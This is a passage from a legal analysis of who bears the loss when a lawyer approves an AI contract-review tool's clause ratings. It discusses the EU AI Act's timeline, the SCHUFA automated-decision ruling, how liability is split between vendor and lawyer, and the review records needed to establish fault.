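The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus" package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for Annex III systems to no later than 2 December 2027. A vendor of contract tools could use Article 14 as a design checklist now, although the Act wouldn't require it to on either date.

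### When a score is already the decision

An EU data protection ruling offers another way to think about a lawyer who approves every green rating. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person. Otherwise, the person could have been left without legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

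The *SCHUFA* ruling wouldn't help the company in the example, because this part of data protection law protects individuals. It could matter if a landlord's lawyer used a tool to rate tenants and rejected everyone it rated red. The reasoning also fits contract review, because the rating is in practice the decision if the lawyer approves every green clause unread. A court hearing a negligence claim wouldn't have to follow *SCHUFA*, but it could also ask whether the lawyer in practice decided anything.

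### Whether the reviewer takes too much of the blame

The vendor designs the tool, knows the most about its errors and limits its liability to perhaps a year's fees, while the lawyer can be liable for the whole loss. Williams calls the wider problem a "misallocation", because legal institutions make the people least able to evaluate AI responsible for evaluating it. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) similarly use medical examples to argue that people who work with AI recommendations have less control over decisions but often remain liable for them.

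The usual argument against making vendors bear the loss is that only the lawyer knows the client's position, such as whether the company urgently needs the supplier, has insurance for third-party claims or would accept an unlimited indemnity to win the deal. The lawyer also chose the tool, charged for the review and has insurance. If vendors had to cover every client's losses, a $60,000 subscription could expose them to claims for many millions, and they would charge much more. Spellbook's terms describe its liability limits as part of the basis for its prices.

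The reply works well for the risk class, which depends on facts the vendor doesn't have, but less well for the finding. If the tool quoted the indemnity but left out the words "without limit", knowing the client's business wouldn't help the lawyer notice the omission. The vendor could more easily have tested for that error across thousands of contracts.

It still seems right that the law firm answers to the client for both kinds of error, because the client hired the firm and shouldn't have to investigate a software supply chain to find someone to sue. The case for changing how the firm and the vendor divide the loss is stronger. A vendor could accept a higher liability limit for errors it can test for, such as incomplete quotations, and leave the lawyer responsible for judgments about the client's risk. Large firms may be able to negotiate this, but a sole practitioner who accepts the vendor's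 standard terms online probably can't.

### Records that help to decide fault

Who bears the loss from a wrong rating depends largely on what the tool displayed and what the lawyer did next. A record of whether she accepted, changed or rejected each rating would help settle the question, especially if it also showed what the tool displayed to her.

| What the record shows | What it suggests |
|---|---|
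| The tool quoted the whole indemnity beside the $200,000 limit in the playbook, and the lawyer accepted green after four seconds | The lawyer probably didn't compare them |
| The tool left out "without limit", and the lawyer never opened the contract | Both the tool and the review were at fault |
| The firm had uploaded an old playbook that allowed unlimited indemnities | The firm made the mistake before the review began |
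| The lawyer changed the rating to red and warned the company, which signed anyway | The company accepted the risk |
| The tool flagged the same clause correctly until the vendor updated it | The vendor may have caused the error, and the firm may have failed to retest the tool |

The record therefore needs the contract and playbook files, the tool's version and original output, the passages the lawyer opened, her decision and a short reason for it. It also needs what the firm told the client about how much it would check. If the client had agreed in writing that the firm would check only a sample, a missed clause outside that sample would be weaker evidence of negligence.

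These details would also help to prove causation. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce expects experts to find out why a system produced a particular output by rerunning and varying the prompts. That works only if someone kept the inputs and the same model is still available. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that Ian Jeffery of the Law Society has called for changes to make it easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. The taskforce sees no need for a new liability regime, but its confidence in expert evidence would be more convincing if firms had to keep such records.

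A firm shouldn't count on the vendor to keep these records. Spellbook deletes its quality-monitoring copies of inputs and outputs within 90 days, and Harvey deletes remaining customer data within 30 days of the end of the contract. These limits protect confidentiality, but in England a client usually has six years to sue, and sometimes longer if the problem was hidden. The AI Act generally requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for only six months, while the company in the example didn't discover its loss for two years.

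If a lawyer's own log shows that she accepted 300 green ratings in 20 minutes, the company's lawyers will use it against her. Some lawyers may respond by leaving each clause on screen for a minute or pasting the same reason into every entry. Rarely changing a rating proves little by itself, so the log should also show whether she caught any errors that the firm had planted as a test.
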